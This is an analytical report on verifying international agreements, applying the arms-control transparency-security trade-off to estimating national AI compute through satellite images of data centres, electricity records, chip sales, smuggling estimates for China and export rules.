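Governments could avoid some of this suspicion by agreeing to limit their weapons and check each other's compliance, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to a transparency–security trade-off. They argue that monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal information that would help the other side attack, such as where defences are weak.

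Their model shows how much monitoring an agreement needs. Let *s* be the chance that a secret attempt to build new weapons succeeds in a given period, and *d* the chance that monitors detect the attempt. *V* is the value of the agreement, meaning what the two sides save by not arming or fighting. *G* is what the cheater gains from the new weapons, compared with being caught, and *c* is the cost of trying. If the future matters almost as much as the present, an agreement can work only if

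(*s* + *d*(1 − *s*)) × *V* ≥ *s* × *G* − *c*

The left side is the cheater's expected loss, since the agreement ends if the attempt succeeds or is detected. The right side is its expected gain. If *V* is 10, *G* is 40, *c* is 1 and *s* is 20 per cent, monitors need at least a 63 per cent chance of detecting an attempt. If the cheater can work slightly faster, raising *s* to 25 per cent, monitors need an 87 per cent chance.

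Suppose spy satellites alone have a 30 per cent chance of detecting an attempt, so the two sides need inspectors. If inspections thorough enough to detect more than 75 per cent of attempts would also reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile, only the first agreement is possible.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. The same powers failed to limit armies and aircraft, partly because Britain feared that inspections would reveal how few military supplies it had. In 1972 the superpowers limited missile silos, which satellites could count. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors because those missiles were mobile. The United States dropped its demand for inspections anywhere at any time and agreed with the Soviet Union on narrower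 ones. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most disputed case. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the security office that protected him. Inspectors had good reason to want access, because the office had also hidden his weapons programmes. But the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him, so inspections that could show he had disarmed could also threaten his safety. American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons, when he was largely protecting himself. Coe and Vaynman argue that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off. That is probably too strong, since some American leaders also wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons.

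Critics think the main obstacle comes earlier. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both governments must first want an agreement. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that China and Russia want to overturn the existing order, so their aims are incompatible with American ones. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state seeking superiority should prefer to get it cheaply. Trachtenberg's argument also does not easily explain why the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaties of 1972 and 1987 despite their incompatible aims. But the critics may well be right about China at present, since it has refused to join arms control talks with the United States and Russia, whose arsenals are several times larger.

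Satellites ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy for anything outsiders can count from above. An agreement limiting silos would need few inspectors at Yumen, but one limiting missiles would require someone to look inside the silos, which might reveal which ones were empty. If China is hiding a smaller number of missiles among many silos, a missile limit would require it to give up the secret that protects them. A silo limit would let China keep that secret, but every empty silo would count as if it held a missile.

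## Estimating AI computing power from data centres and electricity

Large AI data centres, like missile silos, are easy to count from above, since they stay in one place and spend months under construction without a roof. Their compute, the amount of calculation available for training and running AI models, is much harder to estimate because it depends on the chips inside, which satellite images don't show. Analysts compare different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance.

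Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, publishes estimates for about 100 of these sites. Its analysts count the cooling equipment around a building and work out how much electricity the computers could use. They then infer which chips the owner probably installed. The research firm SemiAnalysis does similar work but sells its results privately.

### What a data centre looks like from above

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the main features, using sites in the United States, the Gulf and China.

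| Feature | Appearance from above | What can mislead an analyst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data hall | Very large building with a flat, often white roof | Warehouses look similar but have trucks and loading bays along the sides |
| Substation | Grey lot with steel frames, transformers and cables | It may be indoors, or may serve a neighbour |
| Gas turbines | Rows of large units with round exhaust stacks | The power plant may be somewhere else |
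| Backup generators | Rows of thin rectangles without fans | They look like shipping containers |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large round fans | Other coolers can look much the same |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with a grid of small fans | The fans are distinct only in very sharp images |

No single feature is enough. Epoch looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together.

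Its analysts rarely find a site by searching at random. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land there and recognised the buildings from their match to an Amazon site in Indiana. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, satellite images are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres without such a tip.

Small sites are harder to recognise because their cooling equipment is less distinctive. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, calculate that 10,000 H100-equivalents use about 10 megawatts and could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres. Few American commercial buildings that small have even one cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers would look odd. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit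 in a 12-metre container.

Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small number, and a high detection rate doesn't show how many ordinary factories the classifier would mistake for data centres.

### Checking a company's claims at Ajman and Memphis

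Satellite images are most reliable for tracking construction. In October 2024 the Emirati company Khazna announced it had begun building a 100-megawatt data centre at Ajman. A free Sentinel-2 image taken the day before showed disturbed ground inside a new perimeter, which supported the claim.

On 21 April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. But an image taken on 3 April showed unfinished foundations. The Federation of American Scientists study concludes that the announcement was optimistic, or timed to make progress look faster than it was.

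The early April image by itself cannot disprove the claim, since a fast crew could have built a lot in 18 days, but later images are stronger evidence against it. In late May and June, builders were still adding what were probably concrete slabs, and in late August bare foundation was visible at the eastern end. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". The schedule had also slipped. Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it expected to finish only the initial phase, in December 2026.

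The study's other case is Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. According to the study, xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines in 2024. By April 2025, photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35, which the study calls a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began removing turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from 19 October showed 12 turbines.

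Compliance could be checked by counting here because the limit was a number of turbines and the turbines stood outdoors. A limit on chips could not be checked this way. The photographs were also taken from a plane, and a government is unlikely to let a rival fly one over its data centres. According to the study, satellite images could have revealed the extra turbines too, and its October count makes that plausible.

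### From fans to megawatts

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so Epoch can estimate their power use from the cooling equipment, much as analysts estimated the power of Pakistan's reactors.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the calculation. Analysts first identify the type of cooling and count the units. They also record the number and diameter of the fans and the floor area of each unit. A statistical model, which Epoch built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these measurements into the heat each unit can remove. The next step gives IT power, the electricity that goes to the computers, leaving out cooling and other overheads:

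IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The division is necessary because the cooling equipment also removes heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch estimates the power of the whole site by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and usually by 1.4 for others. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power would need 120 to 140 megawatts in total.

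Epoch tested the first step on a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, which has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, each 3 gallons a minute of flow can remove 4,396 watts of heat, so the towers' capacity is 144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts, or about 212 megawatts.

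The match is close, but it confirms only the cooling capacity. Epoch estimates that each finished Omaha building has 79 megawatts of IT power, well under half of what those seven towers could apparently cool. Google may have installed a lot of spare cooling capacity, in which case an analyst who assumed there was none would greatly overestimate the IT power.

The model's estimates of equipment capacity can also be wrong. Product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on its operating point. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quoted an earlier version of the method, which attributed this range to fan speed. The errors seem smaller in practice. Where Epoch had another figure to compare, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of it. This comparison somewhat understates the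 error, because Epoch had adjusted the model using the same reference data. More broadly, Epoch judges that 80 per cent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, the true value would then usually be between 71 and 140 megawatts.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The mistake resembles the one over the metal ring at Khushab, but Epoch had the advantage of knowing roughly how much power such a building could use. Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, but the cooling model does not cover them because they have no obvious fans outside.

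Epoch therefore looks for other evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Some of the estimates came from direct reports of power capacity and others from Epoch's cooling and chip models.

Colossus is a weaker test because the estimated range is so wide. The Federation of American Scientists study reports that Epoch's cooling-based estimates ran from about 200 to 500 megawatts. The published capacity of 300 megawatts falls within that range, but so would 220 or 480. The study is also not an independent review of the method, because its author had worked on Epoch's satellite analysis.

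The Memphis utility supplied more precise figures. In July 2024 it published a satellite image marking an 8-megawatt substation and a planned 150-megawatt one. Later satellite images showed a third substation about as big as the second, which suggested another 150 megawatts. In May 2025 the utility said the site was receiving 150 megawatts through the first two substations and would get 150 more that autumn. The estimate for the third substation was about right, but only because the utility had already published the capacity of a similar one.

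### From megawatts to chips

Epoch estimates the number of chips by dividing IT power by the electricity each chip needs, including its share of the servers and networking equipment. Suppose a hall has 100 megawatts of IT power and each chip uses one kilowatt. Epoch multiplies chip power by 1.74 for some servers to include the other equipment. At 1.74 kilowatts per chip, the hall can hold about 57,000 chips. If each chip performs as well as 2.5 H100s, they equal about 144,000 H100s.

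The number of fans does not indicate the type of chip. Epoch sometimes learns the chip type from the company. Otherwise it uses estimates of which chips each company owned at the time, and assumes that companies install chips about three months after buying them.

Google's Omaha site shows how much estimates of computing power depend on the assumed compute per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that in September 2026 the site had 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of IT power. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts for the third quarter of 2028. Compute per megawatt would rise 2.7 times, from about 840 H100-equivalents to 2,290. Someone who assumed that compute would grow in proportion to power would predict only 332,000 H100-equivalents in 2028.

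The difference between individual buildings is even greater.

| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026, estimated | 79 MW | 111,000 | 1,400 |
| 4 | January 2028, projected | 79 MW | 304,000 | 3,800 |
| 5 | July 2028, projected | 79 MW | 401,000 | 5,100 |

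The fifth building would have ten times the compute of the first but use the same amount of power, and the two might look almost identical from above.

The later figures are forecasts of what Google will buy. In mid-May 2026 the land for the fourth and fifth buildings was still empty, and the third building looked almost complete. Epoch assumed that the third would open by the end of June, so more than half of the site's "current" compute is in a building that it had not yet seen in operation.

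The same problem occurs on a smaller scale at existing sites. Of the sites Epoch AI covers, Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power, at 1,037 megawatts. But Colossus 2, in the Memphis area, has 36 per cent more compute with 9 per cent less power.

Compute is also growing faster than power at the largest sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten months. At those rates, compute would grow by a factor of about 3.3 in a year and power by about 2.3. A government that tracked only a rival's electricity use would underestimate how fast its compute was growing.

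More efficient chips also make smaller sites more important. Cooling equipment starts to reveal a data centre at roughly 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten equate that much power with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but at the efficiency projected for Omaha's fifth building, it would support about 50,000.

### Electricity records and heat

Public records contain evidence of data centres' electricity use, especially in the United States. Most data centres there need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application usually lists the number of generators and the power of each. Many owners install enough backup power to run the whole site, so the total is a useful guide to peak demand. However, the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup power than main supply. Grid operators also publish some evidence. In 2024, MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United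 States, reported new large customers, many of them data centres.

Grid records miss sites that generate their own electricity. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) identified plans for 177 gigawatts of gas power dedicated to data centres. Developers may never build much of this, but the total is more than ten times the IT power of all the sites in Epoch's database. Private power plants can still be observed, because gas turbines stand outdoors and need air-quality permits. But it can be hard to tell which data centre a plant supplies if the two are far apart. Some of the turbines for Colossus 2, for example, are across the state border in Mississippi.

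A utility's meter readings would show how much electricity a site uses, which for data centres typically averages 60 to 80 per cent of capacity. A steady load day and night would suggest a data centre, but aluminium smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run around the clock. So do cryptocurrency mines, which use large numbers of computers to earn digital money. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official American count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 each. Rival governments would also need the utility's cooperation to see its readings, whereas they can order satellite images without it.

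Thermal satellite images could show whether a data centre is running. SatVu, a London company, makes them at a resolution of 3.5 metres, compared with 100 metres for Landsat. In Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, the company says its images can show when a data centre turns on its cooling or when a substation starts to give off heat. Its example, taken by an earlier satellite whose camera later failed, showed a huge bitcoin mine at Rockdale, Texas. Heat alone would not distinguish such a mine from an AI data centre.

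SatVu launched a replacement, HotSat-2, in March 2026. The company says the satellite recorded heat from an oil refinery in Santiago de Cuba on 25 April, two days before the Cuban government announced that the refinery had restarted. SatVu was promoting its own product, but the example shows that thermal images can reveal a change before the owner announces it.

A series of thermal images might reveal more than a single image. Scher and Thiergart (2025) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly. Analysts would need images from different hours to check this. SatVu hopes its satellites will eventually pass over a site 20 times a day, but it would need many more of them.

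### Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia

China is the hardest of the important cases because analysts have fewer permits to work with and Chinese substations are often indoors. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of the country's largest AI sites. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, is building the site in three zones at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia.

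The finished buildings are nearly identical three-storey blocks, but their roofs differ. In the north zone, one building had three cooling towers and another had no visible cooling equipment. Neither roof had changed for at least six months, so the builders were probably not waiting for a delivery. Buildings in the south and west zones had many more towers. AI servers tend to use over ten times as much power per unit of floor space as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye inferred that the AI chips were in the south and west, and left out the north.

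They found four apparently complete AI buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power. They then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image showed what seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, some fan blades appeared in a different place in each colour, which happens when blades are moving because many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment. Three of the buildings seemed to be running. A local government notice from September implied that the fourth was complete but not yet in operation.

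Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the IT power of the three working buildings at 170 megawatts. This is lower than their cooling capacity because Epoch allowed for empty racks, using a reported occupancy rate of about 76 per cent. That rate is for the whole Horinger development area, so Huawei's own rate could be higher or lower.

Cottier and Bye used the buildings' opening dates and estimates of Huawei's chip sales to calculate that the site had about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Their 90 per cent range is 36,000 to 141,000, an almost fourfold difference.

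Even a range that wide is narrow enough to compare Horinger with a much larger site. Colossus 2 has an estimated 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which makes Horinger about 7 per cent as powerful. Even if Horinger were at the top of its range and Epoch had overestimated Colossus 2 by a factor of 1.4, Horinger would have less than a fifth of Colossus 2's compute. Rival governments could therefore agree that Colossus 2 is much more powerful without agreeing on a figure for either site. They could not use the same estimates to tell whether Horinger had exceeded a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

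### Heim and Pilz's doubts

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, they thought it was difficult to determine the number and type of chips or the power consumption from an image. Analysts can still use images, according to the study, to verify construction and visible equipment independently and to make broad estimates of capacity.

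This reply concedes much of the criticism. Epoch's work since then has weakened the doubt about power, at least for large sites with visible cooling. Its estimates are rough and usually give a site's power capacity rather than its actual use, but they can distinguish a 100-megawatt site from a 300-megawatt one. Heim and Pilz still seem right about chips, since the chip types at both Omaha and Horinger came from estimates of sales and ownership. Historical images may help a little with estimating the number of chips. The study suggests that an image taken before the roof goes on could show how many rows of racks the builders have planned.

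Scher and Thiergart also objected in 2025 that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. The Horinger campus partly answers this objection, because the density of cooling distinguished otherwise identical buildings there. But that comparison worked partly because Cottier and Bye already knew that Huawei ran the campus and had equipped it for AI. For an unknown building, they would also have had to rule out a cryptocurrency mine.

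Images also do not show whose models are running. AI companies often rent computers from other firms, and the terms for each site are often secret. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the original Colossus data centre but its competitor Anthropic as the user. A government that assumed the owner was using the site would attribute its computing power to the wrong company.

### How much of the world's AI compute is visible

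Epoch launched its database in November 2025 with 13 American sites. According to 404 Media, Epoch said these sites represented an estimated 15 per cent of the AI compute that chip manufacturers had delivered worldwide. The figure is a share of computing power, not of the number of data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten restate it as 15 per cent of 20.2 million chips, which is slightly different because one new chip can do the work of several old ones.

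Coverage has tripled since then. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of global AI compute, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79. The range is wide because Epoch has to estimate both the compute at the sites in its database and the world total. Epoch reports a recent count of 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power.

The missing compute is not necessarily secret. Epoch prioritises the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Many data centres below 100 megawatts get little news coverage, and together they could hold a lot of chips.

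Most of the sites in Epoch's database are in the United States. Epoch accepts smaller sites abroad to make it more balanced, and its analysts have searched China's main data centre regions. Cottier and Bye think only two of the Chinese sites they reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: another Huawei site at Wuhu and a VNET site in Inner Mongolia. This makes it less likely that China has an openly built site on the scale of Colossus 2. It is much weaker evidence about China's total compute, which could be spread across many smaller buildings.

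## Counting AI chips through sales and customs records

Epoch's satellite work covers a little under half of the world's AI compute. Sales records could cover much of the rest, because a chip adds to its seller's revenue whether it ends up in a giant data centre or a small office building.

### Few makers and expensive chips

Six companies design most of the world's AI chips: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese firms Huawei and Cambricon. Epoch AI estimates that all other companies probably supply less than 10 per cent of AI computing power. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, about 65 per cent of the total in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Manufacturing is even more concentrated, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors for nearly all the non-Chinese designs. Nvidia's best chips cost tens of thousands of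 dollars each, so large purchases are hard to hide in a company's accounts.

TSMC etches many processors onto each silicon wafer. It then packages the processors with high-bandwidth memory from other companies. A server maker installs the chips, often eight to a server, and sells the servers to a data centre or a reseller. Most of these steps leave some public record.

| Stage | Public record | What the record leaves out |
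| --- | --- | --- |
| Processor | TSMC's revenue from each generation of its technology | Whose chips it made |
| Memory | Suppliers' sales disclosures | Which chips the memory went into |
| Packaging | Reports of TSMC's monthly capacity | How much of it each designer used |
| Chip sale | The designer's quarterly revenue | Usually, the number of chips |
| Server | Customs data | Which chips are inside |
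| Resale | Company registries, tenders and online listings | Sales that nobody advertises |
| Data centre | Permits and satellite images | Who rents the chips |

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how to check estimates of chip sales against earlier stages of production. If an estimate implies more memory or packaging than suppliers could have produced, it must be too high.

Customs data on chips alone are much less useful. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips, and so should import around 15 per cent of global production. It officially imports only $40 billion of chips, 3 per cent of world chip imports. Many of the remaining chips presumably arrive inside phones, computers and servers, which customs officers record under different codes.

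### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia reports how much it earns from computing products each quarter, so analysts can divide that revenue by an average price. In the year to January 2025 it earned $102.3 billion. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 per cent of such revenue comes from hardware, and that the H100 and the similar H200 made up roughly 80 per cent of sales in that period. It puts their average price in 2024 at about $28,200. A simplified version of its calculation is:

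$102.3 billion × 0.97 × 0.80 ÷ $28,200 = 2.8 million chips

Epoch's price range of $25,000 to $32,000 per chip gives an estimate of 2.5 to 3.2 million chips. If the H100 and H200's share of sales could also vary from 75 to 85 per cent, the range widens to 2.3 to 3.4 million.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later gave sales figures that can be compared with the full model's estimates. He said that by October 2025 the company had sold, outside China, 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 6 million of the next generation, called Blackwell. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so the comparable figure is 3 million. Epoch had estimated 4.3 million and 2.5 million. These errors partly cancel out, and if a Blackwell chip equals 2.5 H100s, Epoch's total was about 7 per cent too low. Because Blackwells can be counted in two ways, an agreement that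 limited chips would have to define what counts as one chip.

The method is less reliable for companies that design chips for their own use. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips, but Amazon then disclosed that it had 1.4 million. Epoch had relied partly on its estimates for two large Amazon data centres, and had to guess what share of all Trainium2 chips those centres held. For most chips, Epoch's *AI Chip Sales* gives ranges of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, which is too narrow to have covered that error.

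By the end of 2025 the six companies had sold a total of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, about 60 per cent of all the compute ever sold would be less than a year old, and a government using a year-old count would miss most of its rival's chips.

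Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also uses customs records to estimate where the compute went. Since 2022, 72 per cent has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

### How many chips smugglers took to China

China's share is the hardest to estimate because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers try to leave no records.

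The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, made the best-known early estimate. It searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The listings implied that sellers had about 100,000 H100s in stock, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. For its main estimate, CNAS multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold in a year. Press reports suggested there were 38 to 150 sellers, and each might have sold about 200 to 12,000 chips. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips in 2024, with a 90 per cent range of 20,000 to 800,000.

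Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) updates this approach and adds another, based on court cases and press investigations in which about 282,000 H100-equivalents were alleged to have been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. Epoch reduced this figure to allow for false claims and failed shipments, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. It guessed that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling is detected, most likely about 25 per cent, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud have found similar rates. The estimate depends more on this guess than on any other. If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, a detection rate of 80 per cent would imply a total of 250,000, and a rate of 10 per cent would imply 2 million.

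| H100-equivalents smuggled | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch's total would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS model. Epoch's final range is probably too narrow. Epoch averaged its two methods, which shrinks the range if their errors are unrelated, but both methods rely on some of the same press reports.

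### What prosecutors and reporters found

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. The alleged scheme sent $2.5 billion of servers to a company in South-East Asia. The indictment alleges specifically that servers worth $510 million reached China, and more generally that most of the rest did too.

Electricity figures support the suspicion. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, names the reported buyer as OBON, a firm in Bangkok. The servers it reportedly bought would have needed more than 100 megawatts, and all the data centres in Thailand together have only a few hundred. A little-known firm is unlikely to have had enough data-centre space to run them.

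The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is much less clear. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia checked the company's sites in late 2025 at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Epoch listed these as missing, and they make up almost two-fifths of the H100-equivalents in its list of allegations. Nvidia has since said that it visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If the two companies are right, the total on Epoch's list falls to about 171,000 H100-equivalents.

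But Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in those warehouses. It told American officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, two of which said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. An independent count would be more convincing, because Nvidia sold Megaspeed the chips.

Other reports suggest that Epoch's list is incomplete. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Chinese companies had moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China, more than the 157,000 on Epoch's list. Grunewald notes that some of the 240,000 may be Megaspeed's. Chinese financing documents also indicate that the AI company Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the documents.

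Trade records that name the chips show only a tiny part of this traffic. C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, about $30,000 each.

### Servers that pass through Malaysia

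Comparing both countries' records of a trade, as researchers do with North Korea's suppliers, suggests a much larger flow. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. If the whole gap consisted of AI servers costing $40,000 per chip, it would be about 80,000 chips, roughly a sixth of the number Epoch thinks smugglers took to China.

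Some of the gap could have an innocent explanation. Malaysia has large server factories, including a Super Micro plant that can produce 5,000 racks a month (TrendForce, 2025). If a Singaporean trader buys ordinary servers there and resells them to China, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore while China records an import from Malaysia, because China records where goods were made. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives the same reason for an even bigger mismatch with Taiwan, where China reports importing servers worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China.

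Prices are better evidence. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis calculate that the Malaysian and Indonesian servers in the data are worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average. Ordinary servers rarely cost that much, but a server with eight Blackwell chips easily could, since Epoch estimates that the chips alone cost roughly $260,000 to $340,000. Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

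They also say that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.74 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server, that would be about 860,000 chips. That is nearly twice Epoch's estimate of 466,000, but it also covers most of an additional year. Outsiders cannot fully check the figure because much of the firm's data is private.

### How many chips China makes

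Cambricon is listed on the stock market, so it reports its chip sales in its annual report. It sold 117,436 chips in 2025, of which Epoch thinks about 110,000 were for data centres. Huawei publishes no such number, and estimates for 2025 differ by up to a factor of four. SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 AI chips and the research firm Bernstein projected 700,000, while the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000.

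Part of the disagreement is probably about which chips to count. Huawei has used imported memory and processors made by TSMC, and Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have included only chips made entirely in China. If so, the department's figure is a better measure of how self-sufficient China is than of how much compute it has.

Estimates of total computing power also depend on the mix of chip models. SemiAnalysis estimated that about four-fifths of the chips were the newer 910C, which is more than twice as powerful as the older 910B, while Bernstein expected equal numbers of each. At Epoch's conversion rates, the SemiAnalysis figure comes to about 550,000 H100-equivalents and Bernstein's to 390,000. That is a difference of about 40 per cent in computing power, compared with 15 per cent in the number of chips.

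Memory may limit future production more than processors do. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to be usable, so an analyst who counts only processors could greatly overestimate output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. A large hidden stock of memory, or faster progress by Chinese suppliers, would raise that forecast.

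### Export rules in late 2026

The US government has both loosened and tightened its controls. In December 2025 it allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China under licence. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites a CNAS estimate that the rules would permit sales equal to about 900,000 of these chips. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had arrived by November 2026, so the legal limit is a poor guide to actual trade.

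On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, brought in a much stricter rule. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to avoid the restrictions. Data centres now need a licence to provide "significant" compute from advanced chips to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), shipments to qualifying American-owned buyers in those five countries are exempt from the export licence requirement, but exporters must report them. The reports should help American officials count chips there, though rival governments may not see them.

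### Chips that report their location

Smuggling would be much easier to detect if a chip's location could be verified remotely. In one proposed method, a trusted server sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur from a chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 1,900 kilometres away, would take at least 19 milliseconds. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can't seem closer unless someone has copied its secret key.

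In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on export-controlled chips. In August, Nvidia argued against building "kill switches" and "backdoors" into chips because hackers could exploit them. This is a strong objection to remote shutdown, but a weaker one to location checks in which a chip only responds to timed queries. Nvidia later developed optional software that could show where its customers' chips were.

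The Chinese government objected to the tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip made for China, and cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Beijing has reason to worry about chips that send data to an American company. Location checks could show that a chip was still in Malaysia, but a smuggler could disconnect a chip in China. The missing signal would be suspicious but would not reveal the chip's location. The system would not cover Huawei's chips unless China chose to include them.

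### Users, purposes and idle chips

Even a perfect count of chips by country would not show who uses them. In March 2025, Chinese engineers carried data on hard drives to Malaysia and used Nvidia chips there to build AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). Until the November 2026 rule, Chinese companies could generally rent such chips legally if the owner was not Chinese. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely used chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute, so a count of chips inside China would miss an important part of it.

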